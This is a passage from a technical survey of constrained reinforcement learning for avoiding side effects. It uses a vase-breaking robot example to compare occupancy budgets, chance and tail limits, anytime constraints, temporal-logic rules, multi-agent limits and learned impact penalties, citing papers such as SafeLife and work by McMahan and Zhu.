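*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* has a similar example, the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid. No reward on the grid's cells makes the four policies that do this better than all others. In the two rooms, any reward that makes both "always stay" and "always switch" optimal makes both actions optimal in both rooms, so the every-step policy is optimal too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore treats objectives defined on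 occupancy measures separately from those defined on "trajectory lotteries", which give the probability of every possible opening segment of a run. The two policies' lotteries differ by the second action, since the probability of staying twice is 1/2 under the one-toss policy and 1/4 under the every-step policy.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. This generalizes the first section's result for finite problems. They stress that the two policies can still produce different runs. In their example, one policy repeats an action exactly n times and then stops, while its memoryless counterpart stops after a random number of steps.

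The same thing happens in the vase room. Suppose the robot waits until step 22 and then takes the short way, so the vase is broken from step 23 in every run. This policy's memoryless counterpart takes the short way with probability 0.0108 at each step. The two have identical occupancies, but the counterpart has only a 22% chance of breaking the vase by step 23. Laroche and colleagues also prove that the counterpart can produce any finite stretch of behaviour that the original can. The reverse is false, so a designer who checks a policy with memory and then deploys its memoryless counterpart may see behaviour that the original never showed.

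### Three ways to spend the same budget

Policies with different occupancy measures can have the same expected cost. The table compares three policies that use almost the same amount of a 0.09 budget on the broken vase. For the third, we assume a repair that takes one step and always works.

| Policy | Expected cost | Runs in which the vase breaks | Highest cost of a run | Long-run share of time broken |
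|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way at once, in 10% of runs | 0.09 | 10% | 0.9 | 10% |
| Broken from step 23, in every run | 0.089 | 100% | 0.089 | 100% |
| Broken at step 1 and repaired at once, in every run | 0.09 | 100% | 0.09 | 0% |

A designer who wants few runs with any breakage should prefer the policy in the top row. One who wants no run to cost more than 0.09 should reject that policy and accept the other two. One who cares about the room's long-term condition should prefer the repair. An expected cost cannot express any of these preferences, so each requires a different limit, and most of those limits need a larger state.

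### One run or infinitely many

A designer may deploy an agent only once. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, ask when this makes a difference. Each run has its own empirical occupancy, the share of time it actually spends in each state, and the occupancy measure is the average of these over infinitely many runs. If an objective is linear, its average over single runs equals its value at the occupancy measure, so the number of runs does not matter. For a convex function f, Jensen's inequality gives only

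f(d) ≤ E[ f(empirical occupancy of one run) ]

Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained problems among those where the number of runs does not matter. This is correct for a limit on expected cost but wrong for a limit that must hold in the actual run, since a robot that immediately takes one of the two routes incurs a cost of either 0.9 or 0, never 0.09.

For the distances in the previous section, the best policy can depend on how many runs the distance is measured over. The baseline there takes the short way one time in ten, and a robot that copies it has a total variation distance of 0. But no single run matches the baseline's average. A run by the long way is at a distance of 0.09 and a run by the short way is at 0.81, so the copying robot's single runs have an average distance of 0.162. A robot that always takes the long way never breaks the vase and is at a distance of 0.09 in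 every run, so it is the closest policy to the baseline when distance is measured on single runs.

The gap shrinks with more runs. The copying robot's average χ² divergence is 0.9 over one run and 0.9/K over K independent runs. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove a lower bound on the gap that falls at the same rate for any strongly convex objective. They also correct a suggestion by Mutti and colleagues that the gap disappears when runs are infinitely long. With discounting, it generally remains. With long-run average occupancies, it disappears if every policy ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, but it can remain if there are several such groups and a run ends up in one of them at random.

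The intact goal and the broken goal are two such groups. Irreversible damage tends to create them, because a run that has caused the damage can never return to the undamaged states. A designer concerned with irreversible side effects therefore cannot rely on long runs to eliminate the gap.

Optimising for a single run takes a lot of computation. The agent has to adapt to what has already happened in the run, so Mutti and colleagues make the whole history part of the state. With four states and 20 steps, there can be more than a trillion histories. In one of their tests, an agent had 12 steps to imitate an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The policy optimised for a single run matched these shares every time, while the policy optimised for infinitely many runs sometimes missed them.

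*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) replaces the history with a running occupancy, a vector that records the discounted time spent so far on each state-action pair. The vector is easier to update than the history, but it has just as many possible values. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard even for smooth convex objectives, by encoding the question of whether some numbers in a given set add up to a target. At each step the agent includes or skips one number, and the objective to minimize is the squared difference between the sum and the target.

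In practice, they plan during the run. At every step, a tree search simulates 4,000 possible continuations from the current state and running occupancy. In imitation tasks, the average squared distance from the target occupancy was 0.02 in one environment and 0.04 in another, compared with 0.05 and 0.07 for the best policy for infinitely many runs. In a third environment, planning during the run made no difference. The method needs a simulator, and the running occupancy has one entry per state-action pair.

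### Chance limits and tail limits

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some amount. A tail limit restricts the average cost of the worst runs, usually as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. A policy can satisfy one and violate the other. Suppose that in a room with ten vases, a clumsy robot breaks one vase in 10% of runs, while a reckless robot breaks all ten in 1% of runs. Both break 0.1 vases per run on average. If a chance constraint allows breakage in at most 5% of runs, the reckless robot satisfies it and the clumsy one does not. If a tail limit allows an average of five broken vases over the worst 1% of runs, the clumsy robot satisfies it with an average of one, while the reckless robot violates it with an average of ten.

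The first section mentioned one tail limit, Tabas and colleagues' budget on the amount by which costs exceed a threshold α. If that budget is δ, the CVaR at level β, which is the average over the worst 1−β of cases, satisfies

CVaR ≤ α + δ/(1−β)

For the broken vase, with α = 0, δ = 0.09 and β = 0.9, the bound is 0.9. This bound applies to moments drawn with the random clock from the first section, not to whole runs. If the vase is broken from step 23 in every run, the worst tenth of moments has an average cost of 0.89, because the vase is broken in nearly all of them, while the worst tenth of runs has an average cost of 0.089, because all runs are alike. We can therefore learn little from the bound on moments about how harm is spread across runs.

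To limit the total cost of whole runs, the planner can include the cost so far in the state. It then applies a penalty at the end of a task of fixed length. For a chance constraint, the penalty is 1 if the total exceeds the allowed amount and 0 otherwise. For a tail limit, it is any excess over α. The expected value of either penalty is linear in the occupancy measure of the augmented state. If costs are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and a run has 100 steps, there are up to 1,001 possible totals, and the state must also include time. If costs have many decimal places, the number of totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

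### Limits that hold in every run

Some limits should hold in every run and at every moment. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car that must not run out of fuel. Fuel use is the cost, the tank's capacity is the budget and refuelling is a negative cost. A route can use an acceptable amount of fuel on average and still leave the car with an empty tank halfway. The paper's anytime constraint therefore requires the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every step with probability 1.

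To stay within an impact limit on every run without giving up reward unnecessarily, an agent has to remember how much impact it has already had. Suppose a task has two steps and a total impact limit of 1. Step one has an impact of 0 or 1 with equal probability. At step two, the agent can collect a reward by taking an action with an impact of 1. An agent that doesn't know the impact of step one must always decline, because the action might exceed the limit. An agent that remembers can collect the reward whenever step one had no impact, which is half the time.

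McMahan and Zhu therefore add the cumulative cost to the state. Starting from the initial state, they list every combination of state and cost that the agent can reach by taking only actions that are certain to stay within the budget. The result is an ordinary MDP, as with the zero constraint in the second section, but with a larger state. In the vase room, a cost of 1 for the act of breaking the vase and a budget of 0 exclude all three policies in the table.

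Finding the best policy under this kind of limit is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the problem includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. At step i the agent takes or leaves item i, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. With two or more such limits, even finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard. The best attainable return can also fall abruptly when the limit is tightened slightly, whereas under a limit on expected cost it is a concave function of the limit.

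Many practical cases are easier. If the costs have few digits, there are few possible totals, and the planner can solve the augmented problem in polynomial time. Otherwise, the planner can round the totals. The resulting policy achieves at least the optimal return but may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount. Rounding also takes polynomial time, provided that no single cost is extremely large.

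McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to chance constraints and to deterministic policies under expected-cost budgets. Past spending is no longer enough here, because whether the agent may take a risk in one branch of the future depends on the risks it would take in the others. The state instead includes a remaining budget b. When the agent acts, it also decides what budget b(s′) it will have in each possible next state s′, subject to

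c(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) b(s′) ≤ b

Suppose chance decides which of several rooms a robot enters, and in each room it can hurry, at some risk to a vase. The planner must choose in advance the rooms where the robot will hurry, keeping the total risk within b. This is another knapsack problem, and it arises at every step of the calculation. If randomising is allowed, the robot can hurry with some probability in one room, and the problem with an expected-cost budget becomes easy to solve again.

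McMahan's method goes through the possible next states one at a time and rounds the running total up to a multiple of a small unit. It finds, in polynomial time, a policy that has at least the optimal return and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen ε. According to McMahan, chance constraints had gone more than a decade without even an approximate polynomial-time algorithm. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of limits, so the method is better suited to two or three limits than to thirty.

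### Delay

As the second section noted, a policy that breaks the vase in every run can satisfy a budget of 0.09 by doing so late enough. A more general version of Tabas and colleagues' effective horizon gives the exact step. For a tolerance ε, it is the smallest number of steps that together carry at least 1−ε of the total weight, which is

K = ln ε / ln γ, rounded up

A policy that causes permanent damage in every run still satisfies an occupancy budget of ε if the damage begins at step K or later. For ε = 0.09, K is 23 when γ = 0.9 and 240 when γ = 0.99.

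This does not always give the agent a reason to delay. In the vase room, a robot that waits until step 22 before taking the short way has a return of only 0.089, because its reward starts late too. More generally, if the agent's gain from the damage starts when the damage does and has the same discount factor, delay reduces the gain and the damage counted against the budget by the same proportion. The agent therefore gets the same return per unit of budget whether it breaks the vase early in a few runs or late in all of them.

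The agent benefits from delaying damage if its gain does not depend on the timing. Suppose the robot has reached the goal by the long way and gets a bonus at step 30 if a shelf is clear. The only way to clear the shelf is to knock off the vase on it. If the robot does this on arrival at step 2, the vase is broken from step 3, which counts as 0.729 against the budget, so the budget allows it in 12% of runs. If the robot waits until step 29, the breakage counts as 0.9^30, or 0.042. The robot can then break the vase in every run, collect the full bonus and leave half the budget unused.

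One remedy is to keep a separate occupancy vector for each step, as the first section described for tasks of fixed length, and to cap the probability of the vase being broken at each step. With a cap of 0.1, the robot can clear the shelf in at most 10% of runs, no matter when it does so. If nobody can repair the vase, a cap at the last step is enough, because a vase broken earlier will still be broken then. Using separate vectors multiplies the number of unknowns in the linear program by the number of steps. The method still cannot distinguish the one-toss policy from the every-step policy, because their probabilities are the same at every step.

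Another remedy is to limit the long-run average occupancy. A vase that stays broken, whether from step 23 or step 1,000,000, has an average occupancy of 1 in that run, so a limit of 0.09 allows permanent breakage in at most 9% of runs. But this limit ignores temporary breakage, because a vase that lies in pieces for 1,000 steps before someone repairs it adds nothing to the average. Santos and colleagues (2024) mention a stricter version, studied since the 1980s, in which the average cost must stay below a threshold in every run. In the vase room, where a run's long-run average is either 0 or 1, any threshold below 1 forbids permanent breakage.

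### Order and repetition

Some harm depends on the order of events or on how often something happens. In the two rooms, the state needs one extra bit to record whether the robot has tracked mud into the clean room. At γ = 0.9, a bit for whether the robot has ever left its starting room has an expected occupancy of 0.45 under the one-toss policy and 0.82 under the every-step policy, so with this bit in the state, a linear limit can separate the two policies.

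Knowing which bits to add is harder if nobody has written down what makes a run harmful. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) learn this from examples in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. In one of their environments, a car can drive quickly through puddles. Doing so for more than 25% of the route counts as a mild side effect if no pedestrians are near, while splashing pedestrians counts as severe. In another, a robot pushes a box across a rug, and the damage depends on how much of the rug is dirty by the end.

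People first label complete runs as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. An algorithm then fits a finite-state controller, a small machine with a handful of memory nodes. At each step the controller moves between nodes according to a few features, such as whether there is a puddle and whether the car is going fast. When the run ends, the controller predicts its category. The planner solves the usual linear program over pairs of ordinary state and controller node, with limits on the frequency of each category and on how much of the task's return the agent may give up.

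For the box task, an eight-node controller trained on 75 labelled runs classified 91% of 305 new runs correctly. For the car, a seven-node controller trained on 300 runs was right 89% of the time. The controllers' memory therefore multiplied the number of states by only seven or eight. In 10,000 simulated runs of the resulting policies, the car caused no side effects at any of the three slack levels tested, from 15% to 25% of the task's value. The box robot caused none at 20% or 25%, and at 15% the planner found no solution. These policies did better than the classifiers' error rates might suggest, perhaps partly because the limits were set at zero, so the planner had to avoid every run to which the controller assigned any chance of harm.

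The comparison was with the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, which ranks the task above side effects. Its policies caused severe side effects in at least 94% of runs in almost every setting. The method assigns harm to single steps, so it could not represent these side effects. It also splits the slack between states, which is far too strict, as shown in the section on penalties and budgets. Srivastava and colleagues confirm this with a small example in which wrapping the box protects the rug but uses all the slack. The policy from their linear program wraps the box, while the older method's policy dirties the rug even with a perfect model of the side effects.

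The method still needs someone to choose the features, and people to label harmful runs that have already happened. Delay also remains a problem, because the method counts the harm when the run ends and applies that step's discount. If the limit were 0.09 instead of zero, a harmful run of about 240 steps would satisfy it at the experiments' γ of 0.99.

### Temporal-logic constraints

If the designer can state the rule, there is no need to learn it. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about whole runs, such as "the vase is never broken" or "whenever the robot opens the front door, it later closes it". The second rule applies to the shop trip in the section on impact penalties, where the agent had no reason to close the door behind it.

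In *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) maximise the probability that a run satisfies one such statement while requiring another to hold with at least a given probability. In their opening example, one action is always safe and reaches a target half the time. Another reaches it more often but leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.4. If the agent maximises the probability of reaching the target safely, it always takes the risky action. If it maximises the probability of reaching the target but must stay safe in at least 90% of runs, it takes the risky action with probability 1/4.

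The planner turns each statement into an automaton, which reads the run step by step and tracks what matters for the rule. For the front door, it needs to record only whether the robot has opened the door and not yet closed it. The planner adds the automaton's state to the ordinary state, then looks for end components, which are groups of states where the agent can stay forever and keep revisiting every state in the group. Every run eventually settles in an end component, and which one it settles in determines whether the run satisfies the statement.

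The linear program therefore does not need discounted occupancies. Its unknowns are the probabilities of settling in each maximal end component and of leaving it by each exit, and it has one balance equation per component. Researchers who verify systems with known transition probabilities have used similar programs for years. The program is moderate in size once the automata are built, but in the worst case an automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the statement.

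The best policy may have to randomize once, at the start, and stick to the result. Suppose the robot can keep returning to a marked state or leave it for good. The designer wants it to return forever, but also requires that it eventually stop in 90% of runs. A memoryless policy that leaves with any positive probability on each visit will eventually leave with probability 1. The best policy decides at the start, returning forever in 10% of runs and leaving in the rest. Under discounting, a memoryless policy could have matched its occupancies, but here randomizing at every step instead of once makes the task fail. Wagner and colleagues prove that a mixture of two memoryless policies on the combined state is always enough, and that one suffices when the constraint must hold with probability 1.

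These statements are also insensitive to delay. "Later closes it" is true even if the robot takes a million steps to close the door. A designer can require that it close the door within five steps, but this needs an automaton that counts to five. If the task is to reach the goal eventually, the vase robot gains nothing by taking the short way, but it also has no reason to hurry. When the transition probabilities are unknown, Wagner and colleagues' learning method approaches the best policy in the limit, but no method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after any fixed number of steps.

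### Many agents

Separate budgets do not limit the harm that several agents do together. If ten robots work in ten vase rooms and each takes the short way with probability 0.1, each is within its budget of 0.09. If they act independently, at least one vase breaks in 65% of runs. The probability of a break is the same if they all have to pass a single shared vase.

When costs simply add up, the designer can divide the budget among the robots. If each robot gets 0.009, it takes the short way with probability at most 0.01, and the chance that any vase breaks is at most 10%. The robots can still plan separately, so this requires no extra computation. But it reduces the return and may make the task infeasible if each robot causes some unavoidable damage.

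Division is harder when the harm depends on what the agents do at the same time. Tabas and colleagues study buildings that each manage their own energy use while sharing a power network. Each building's consumption may be harmless, but if all of them draw power at once, the voltage can leave its safe range. A cost function for this harm has to depend on the joint state of all the buildings. Even ten vase rooms have 4^10 joint states, more than a million, and ten robots with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. Tabas and colleagues avoid listing joint states by having a coordinator check the shared limits during training and send every agent the same multipliers. After training, each agent acts on its own observations without communicating.

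The agents' separate occupancy measures also don't show whether their accidents coincide. If the ten robots run the same software with the same random seed, they all take the short way in the same runs. If each takes it with probability 0.1, all ten vases break in 10% of runs, whereas ten independent robots would break all ten once in ten billion runs. Dividing the budget by ten makes the joint accident ten times rarer, but the accident still destroys every vase.

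## Learning under these constraints in large state spaces

The linear program has one unknown for each state-action pair, and each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states. A room with 30 vases has 2^30 combinations of whole and broken vases, about a billion, before counting the robot's positions. That is too many states for a planner to solve for the occupancy of each one.

In large state spaces, agents learn from sampled runs, usually with neural networks in place of tables. The difficulty depends on what the agent must estimate to apply the limit, which may be an expected cost, the occupancy of particular states, or auxiliary values.

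### What the agent has to estimate

For a budget on a known cost, the agent needs only the number ⟨d,c⟩, which it can estimate by averaging the discounted cost over many runs. In the vase room, when the robot takes the short way one time in ten, a run costs either 0.9 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.27. After 900 runs, the average has a standard error of 0.009, a tenth of the budget of 0.09. The same 900 runs would be enough in a room with a billion states, because the error depends on how much the cost varies between runs, not on the number of states. Rare harm is harder to estimate. If an accident happens once in 10,000 runs, there is a 91% chance that none of the 900 runs includes one.

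Caps on the occupancy of many individual states require an estimate of d(s) itself, and a divergence limit requires the ratio of d to d_base, which the discriminator in the section on baseline policies provides. A common way to estimate d(s) in a continuous space is kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump at each visited state and adds up the bumps. Its accuracy falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many samples, but halving that of a kernel estimate of a smooth density takes about 11 times as many in three dimensions, 32 times in six and 4,096 times in twenty.

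Reversibility and attainable utility use ordinary budgets, but their costs depend on auxiliary values, each of which is the solution to a separate planning problem. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so a million states require a trillion values. The main difficulty is learning the cost c, and the occupancy measure adds little to it.

If the learned cost ĉ(s,a) is never wrong by more than e, then ⟨d,ĉ⟩ and ⟨d,c⟩ differ by at most e, because d sums to 1. A policy within the estimated budget therefore exceeds the true budget by at most e. But a network that is accurate on its training data can be badly wrong elsewhere. An agent that maximises reward within the estimated budget has an incentive to go where the estimate is too low.

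### Shrinking the linear program

Approximate linear programming keeps the program but replaces the flow constraints with a smaller number of weighted sums. The designer chooses K features φ_k(s) and requires only, for each of them,

Σ_s φ_k(s) d(s) = (1−γ) Σ_s φ_k(s) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) E[ φ_k(s′) | s,a ]

Every true occupancy measure satisfies these equations, but other vectors do too, so the program's solution may be better than any policy can achieve. In the vase room, suppose we use one feature that is 1 everywhere and another that is 1 only in the start state. The program can then send the robot the short way in every run and still assign the remaining 0.9 of its time to the goal with the vase intact. This solution has an impact cost of 0, but the true cost of taking the short way in every run is 0.9.

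Adding a third feature, equal to 1 in the broken goal, restores the equation d(broken goal) = 9 d(start, short), and the policy that the program selects then stays within the budget. The program still overestimates the return. It constrains only the combined time in the corridor and the intact goal, so its solution skips the corridor and gives the long way a return of 0.9 instead of 0.81. In general, the reported cost of a policy is exact if some weighted sum of the features equals the expected future cost from every state under that policy. A designer can therefore use crude features for the task as long as the features for the side effect are good.

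The smaller program still has an unknown for every state-action pair, so planners usually sample the pairs or restrict the form of d. In a continuous space, the program has infinitely many unknowns. In *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) say they use reinforcement learning because this case lacks a convenient approximation.

Successor features also compress the occupancy measure. For a given policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature:

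ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ E[ ψ(s′,a′) ]

If the cost is a weighted sum of the features, c(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), then the expected cost is 1−γ times the average of w·ψ over the starting states and first actions, where ψ is the policy's successor features. With one feature for each goal state in the vase room, the normalised average of ψ is (0.81(1−p), 0.9p). The weights (1,1) give the return, and (0,1) give the cost of the broken vase. A designer can change the cost by changing only the weights, but ψ is specific to one policy, so the agent has to relearn it when the policy changes.

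An auxiliary value is the return of the best policy for an auxiliary goal, so successor features of the current policy do not give it. An agent can store successor features for several policies and use the highest return among those policies as its estimate, which is a lower bound on the true value. An impact penalty subtracts one auxiliary value from another, so underestimating both can make the penalty too large or too small.

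### Training a policy to meet a budget

Primal-dual training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The agent trains for a while on the reward r − λc and estimates its expected cost. It then raises λ if the cost is over budget and lowers it if the cost is under:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η(⟨d,c⟩ − ε) )

Here η is a step size. In the vase room, the exact planner jumps from one route to the other at λ = 0.1. A neural network changes more gradually, but it can still swing back and forth across the limit.

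Wolf and colleagues measured these swings in agents that had to explore as widely as possible within a limit. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training in a gridworld, a primal-dual method was within 0.01 of satisfying the limit at 51% of checkpoints, compared with 92% for their penalty on the squared excess. In a simulated task where the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart while keeping the cart near the centre, the figures were 53% and 94%. The occupancy averaged over all checkpoints may satisfy the limit, but a developer normally deploys one network, and averaging the weights of two networks does not average their occupancies.

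Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep each new policy within the budget. It uses recent runs to estimate how small changes to the network's parameters would affect the return and the cost. It then takes the step that most improves the estimated return while keeping the estimated cost within budget and the action probabilities close to their previous values. If no such step exists, it reduces the cost first.

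The closeness condition is needed because the estimates are linear approximations of nonlinear effects. Suppose a parameter θ sets the robot's probability of taking the short way to p = 1/(1+e^−θ), and p is now 0.05, which gives a cost of 0.045. By the linear estimate, θ can rise by 1.05 before the cost reaches the limit of 0.09. A step of that size would raise p to 0.131 and the cost to 0.118. If no step may exceed 0.5 and the estimate is recomputed after each one, two steps bring the cost to 0.092, and later steps can correct the small excess.

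For a limit that is nonlinear in d, Wolf and colleagues turn each update into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its occupancy measure from the sampled state-action pairs.
2. Calculate how much the penalised objective would change if the policy spent slightly more time on each pair.
3. Use these numbers as rewards for one policy update on the same runs, then start again.

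A squared penalty with weight w on exceeding a KL limit reduces the reward for each state-action pair by 2w × (excess over the limit) × log(d/d_base), plus a constant that has no effect. The agent therefore loses reward for pairs it visits more often than the baseline does, but only while it is over the limit.

In a small environment, step 1 consists of counting visits, each weighted by its discount. In a continuous one, Wolf and colleagues fit a density model to the sampled pairs by maximum likelihood. They tested this with an agent that had to explore a plane while staying close to a reference policy that always heads for the centre. As they loosened the KL limit, the agent covered the plane more evenly.

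### A cap for every state

Qin and colleagues put a minimum and a maximum on the occupancy of each state. They give each state two multipliers, σ₋(s) for the minimum and σ₊(s) for the maximum, and train the agent on the reward r + σ₋ − σ₊. After each round, their method estimates the occupancies. It raises σ₊ where the agent spends too much time and σ₋ where the agent spends too little. It lowers each multiplier where the corresponding limit has slack. In continuous spaces, the method estimates occupancies with a kernel density estimate, stores the multipliers at sample points and interpolates between them.

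In the main test, electric cars cross a map of Manhattan with 1,024 junctions and 137 charging stations. The cars must not run low on energy, which favours long charging stops, and must not crowd any station, which favours short ones. All the methods met the energy limit. Three earlier methods, including CPO, exceeded the crowding limits at some stations, while the new method stayed within them and earned the highest reward.

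Qin and colleagues present density limits as a way to avoid designing a cost function, but a cap on one state is equivalent to a budget with a cost of 1 in that state, so the designer replaces a list of costs with a list of caps. This works well for charging stations, each of which has a known capacity. It helps less with side effects, because nobody can set sensible caps for a billion combinations of broken and intact vases. A single cap on all states with a broken vase is practical, but it is an ordinary expected-cost limit and requires no density estimate. Kernel density estimates can also fail to distinguish a cracked vase from an intact one, because their camera images differ little and a wide kernel centered on either image would cover both.

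### Which guarantees survive approximation

The zero duality gap from the section on penalties and budgets holds when optimizing over all possible policies, but a particular network may be unable to represent the best one. The agent can also do damage while it is learning. Theory from 2026 covers these problems only under restrictive assumptions.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies agents that have few enough states to list and must satisfy the budget in every episode while they learn. The agent starts with a policy known to be safe. Before each episode, it calculates a pessimistic bound on the cost of a candidate policy, then chooses randomly between the two policies, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within budget. Suppose the vase robot's budget is 0.09, the long way is known to have zero cost, and the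 bound for a candidate policy is 0.9. The robot must choose the long way with probability (0.9 − 0.09)/0.9 = 0.9. If more data lower the bound to 0.18, the probability falls to 0.5.

With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode, although the actual cost of an episode can exceed it. The method needs a starting policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and it learns more slowly as that margin shrinks. Zuo and Stradi show that a small margin makes any safe method perform worse. A budget of zero on non-negative costs leaves no margin, so these results do not apply to locked features.

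Regret is the total return that the agent loses while learning, relative to the best policy within the budget. Zuo and Stradi prove a regret bound for the basic method whose leading term grows with the number of states times the square root of the number of episodes. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so it at least quadruples the episodes needed to guarantee a given average loss. The guarantee of Wolf and colleagues covers the final network and not just an average, but it applies only to finite environments and also scales poorly. Its bound on the number of runs grows with roughly the cube of the number of state-action pairs, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 64.

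Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, prove a bound that does not mention the number of states. They assume that the transition probabilities have low rank, meaning that they factor into two lists of k numbers:

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a) · μ(s′)

Here μ(s′) is a vector for the next state, not the starting distribution. The probability of being in s′ at the next step is the dot product of μ(s′) and the average of φ over the current state-action probabilities. That average has k entries, so k numbers summarise the agent's effect on the next state, however many states there are. The reward and the constrained quantity must also be linear in φ.

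The agent has to learn φ. In each round, it looks for features that predict a wide class of next-step values, using an adversary to find the values they predict worst. It then fits optimistic estimates of the return and the constrained total, updates its policy, and adjusts a multiplier. Over K rounds, the total loss of return and the total violation both grow no faster than K^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average loss may therefore take 16 times as many rounds.

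This guarantee is weaker for side effects than it appears, because Liu and colleagues add up the violations so that rounds under the limit offset rounds over it. They also leave out the extra runs in which the agent tries random actions to learn its features. With six steps per episode, these make up 12 of every 13 runs, and the agent can break a vase in them too.

The low-rank assumption fails in environments where waiting changes nothing, which are the standard setting for impact measures. When the agent waits, each state leads back only to itself, so no two states share a next state and k must be at least the number of states. For a room with 30 vases, each intact or broken, k would be at least a billion, and the bound grows with k².

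Liu and colleagues tested a simplified version, which the theorem does not cover, on a task where the agent sees noisy images and must find a sequence of correct actions. With six steps, it was the only method to get close to the maximum reward of 1 within the limit. With eight steps, its best reward averaged 0.69, while CPO had fewer violations but got almost no reward. With twelve steps, the new method also failed, getting a reward of 0.02.

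### Side effects in SafeLife

*Conway's Game of Life* is a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and small disturbances can spread across it unpredictably. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) turned it into a test of side effects in which an agent moves through the grid, creates and destroys cells, and gets rewards for some of these changes. According to the paper, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

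Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) attempted this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The reward depends only on grey or red cells, and the side effect is damage to green patterns. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to this score.

The main obstacle was learning the auxiliary values. In small gridworlds, one can assign random rewards to states and compute the values exactly, but a random reward over SafeLife images would take far too long to learn. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward instead:

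1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder learns to compress what it sees into one number. That number is the auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, a network learns the auxiliary values Q(s,a).
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on its task reward minus λ|Q(s,a) − Q(s,no-op)|, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The value network does not change during step 3, so the impact measure is a fixed function of state and action. A designer could therefore limit its expected total with a constraint that is linear in occupancy, although Turner and colleagues tested it only as a penalty.

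The table compares the penalised agent with one trained by the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

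A simpler penalty on the distance from the starting state led to fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, where little changes unless the agent changes it. However, the agent earned less reward with this penalty, and usually earned none when cells appeared at random, which is a known weakness of the starting-state baseline.

The 28% figure is probably optimistic. In separate runs on the same task with the default settings, the penalised agent caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalised one, and results varied with the randomly generated levels. The main comparison also tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects tended to increase, although the penalty still reduced them.

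The multiplier λ again had a limited useful range. The agent became more cautious when the final value of λ was 0.5 instead of 0.1, and it stopped moving at higher values. Raising λ slowly helped because the agent could learn the task before the penalty became large.

Turner and colleagues were surprised that a single auxiliary reward worked so well and that four and eight worked poorly. They suspect that one is enough to detect damage because destroying a pattern reduces the attainable value of most goals. They also found that auxiliary rewards built from a more detailed compression were harder to learn. Replacing the autoencoder with a random projection of the image cut side effects by 48% in the task with random cells, but by little in the others. A penalty that is correct in theory can therefore fail because the agent learns its values badly. The method also does nothing to prevent damage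 during training.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

An agent can also learn about irreversible changes without solving an auxiliary planning problem. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) samples pairs of observations from past runs and trains a network to predict which came first. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible change probably separates them. For example, intact vases come before broken ones, so the two are easy to order. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* motivates this approach by noting that judging reversibility normally requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which a reinforcement learning agent lacks.

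*Learning to Undo* (2025), a later paper that combines this signal with rollbacks, gives the definition. The precedence ψ(s′,s) is the share of all pairs of visits to s and s′ in which s′ comes later. Suppose half of all three-step runs go whole, broken, whole, and the other half go whole, whole, broken. The vase is broken after it is whole in three of the four pairs, so the precedence of "broken" over "whole" is 0.75. A value near 1 suggests that the change is irreversible, and a value near 0.5 that it is reversible. The score of an action is the average precedence of its possible next states over the present one. (The paper's explanation of values near 1 reverses the two states, but its formula for actions uses this order.)

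Precedence depends on what the agents in the data did, whereas the reversibility cost in the section on returning home depends on what the best return policy could do. If a robot could glue the vase but never does so in the data, the break looks irreversible. The method can also misclassify the passage of time as damage. If a clock is visible in every image, the network can order all observations perfectly, so every action looks irreversible. The same happens if a designer adds the time step to the state, as several limits in earlier sections require.

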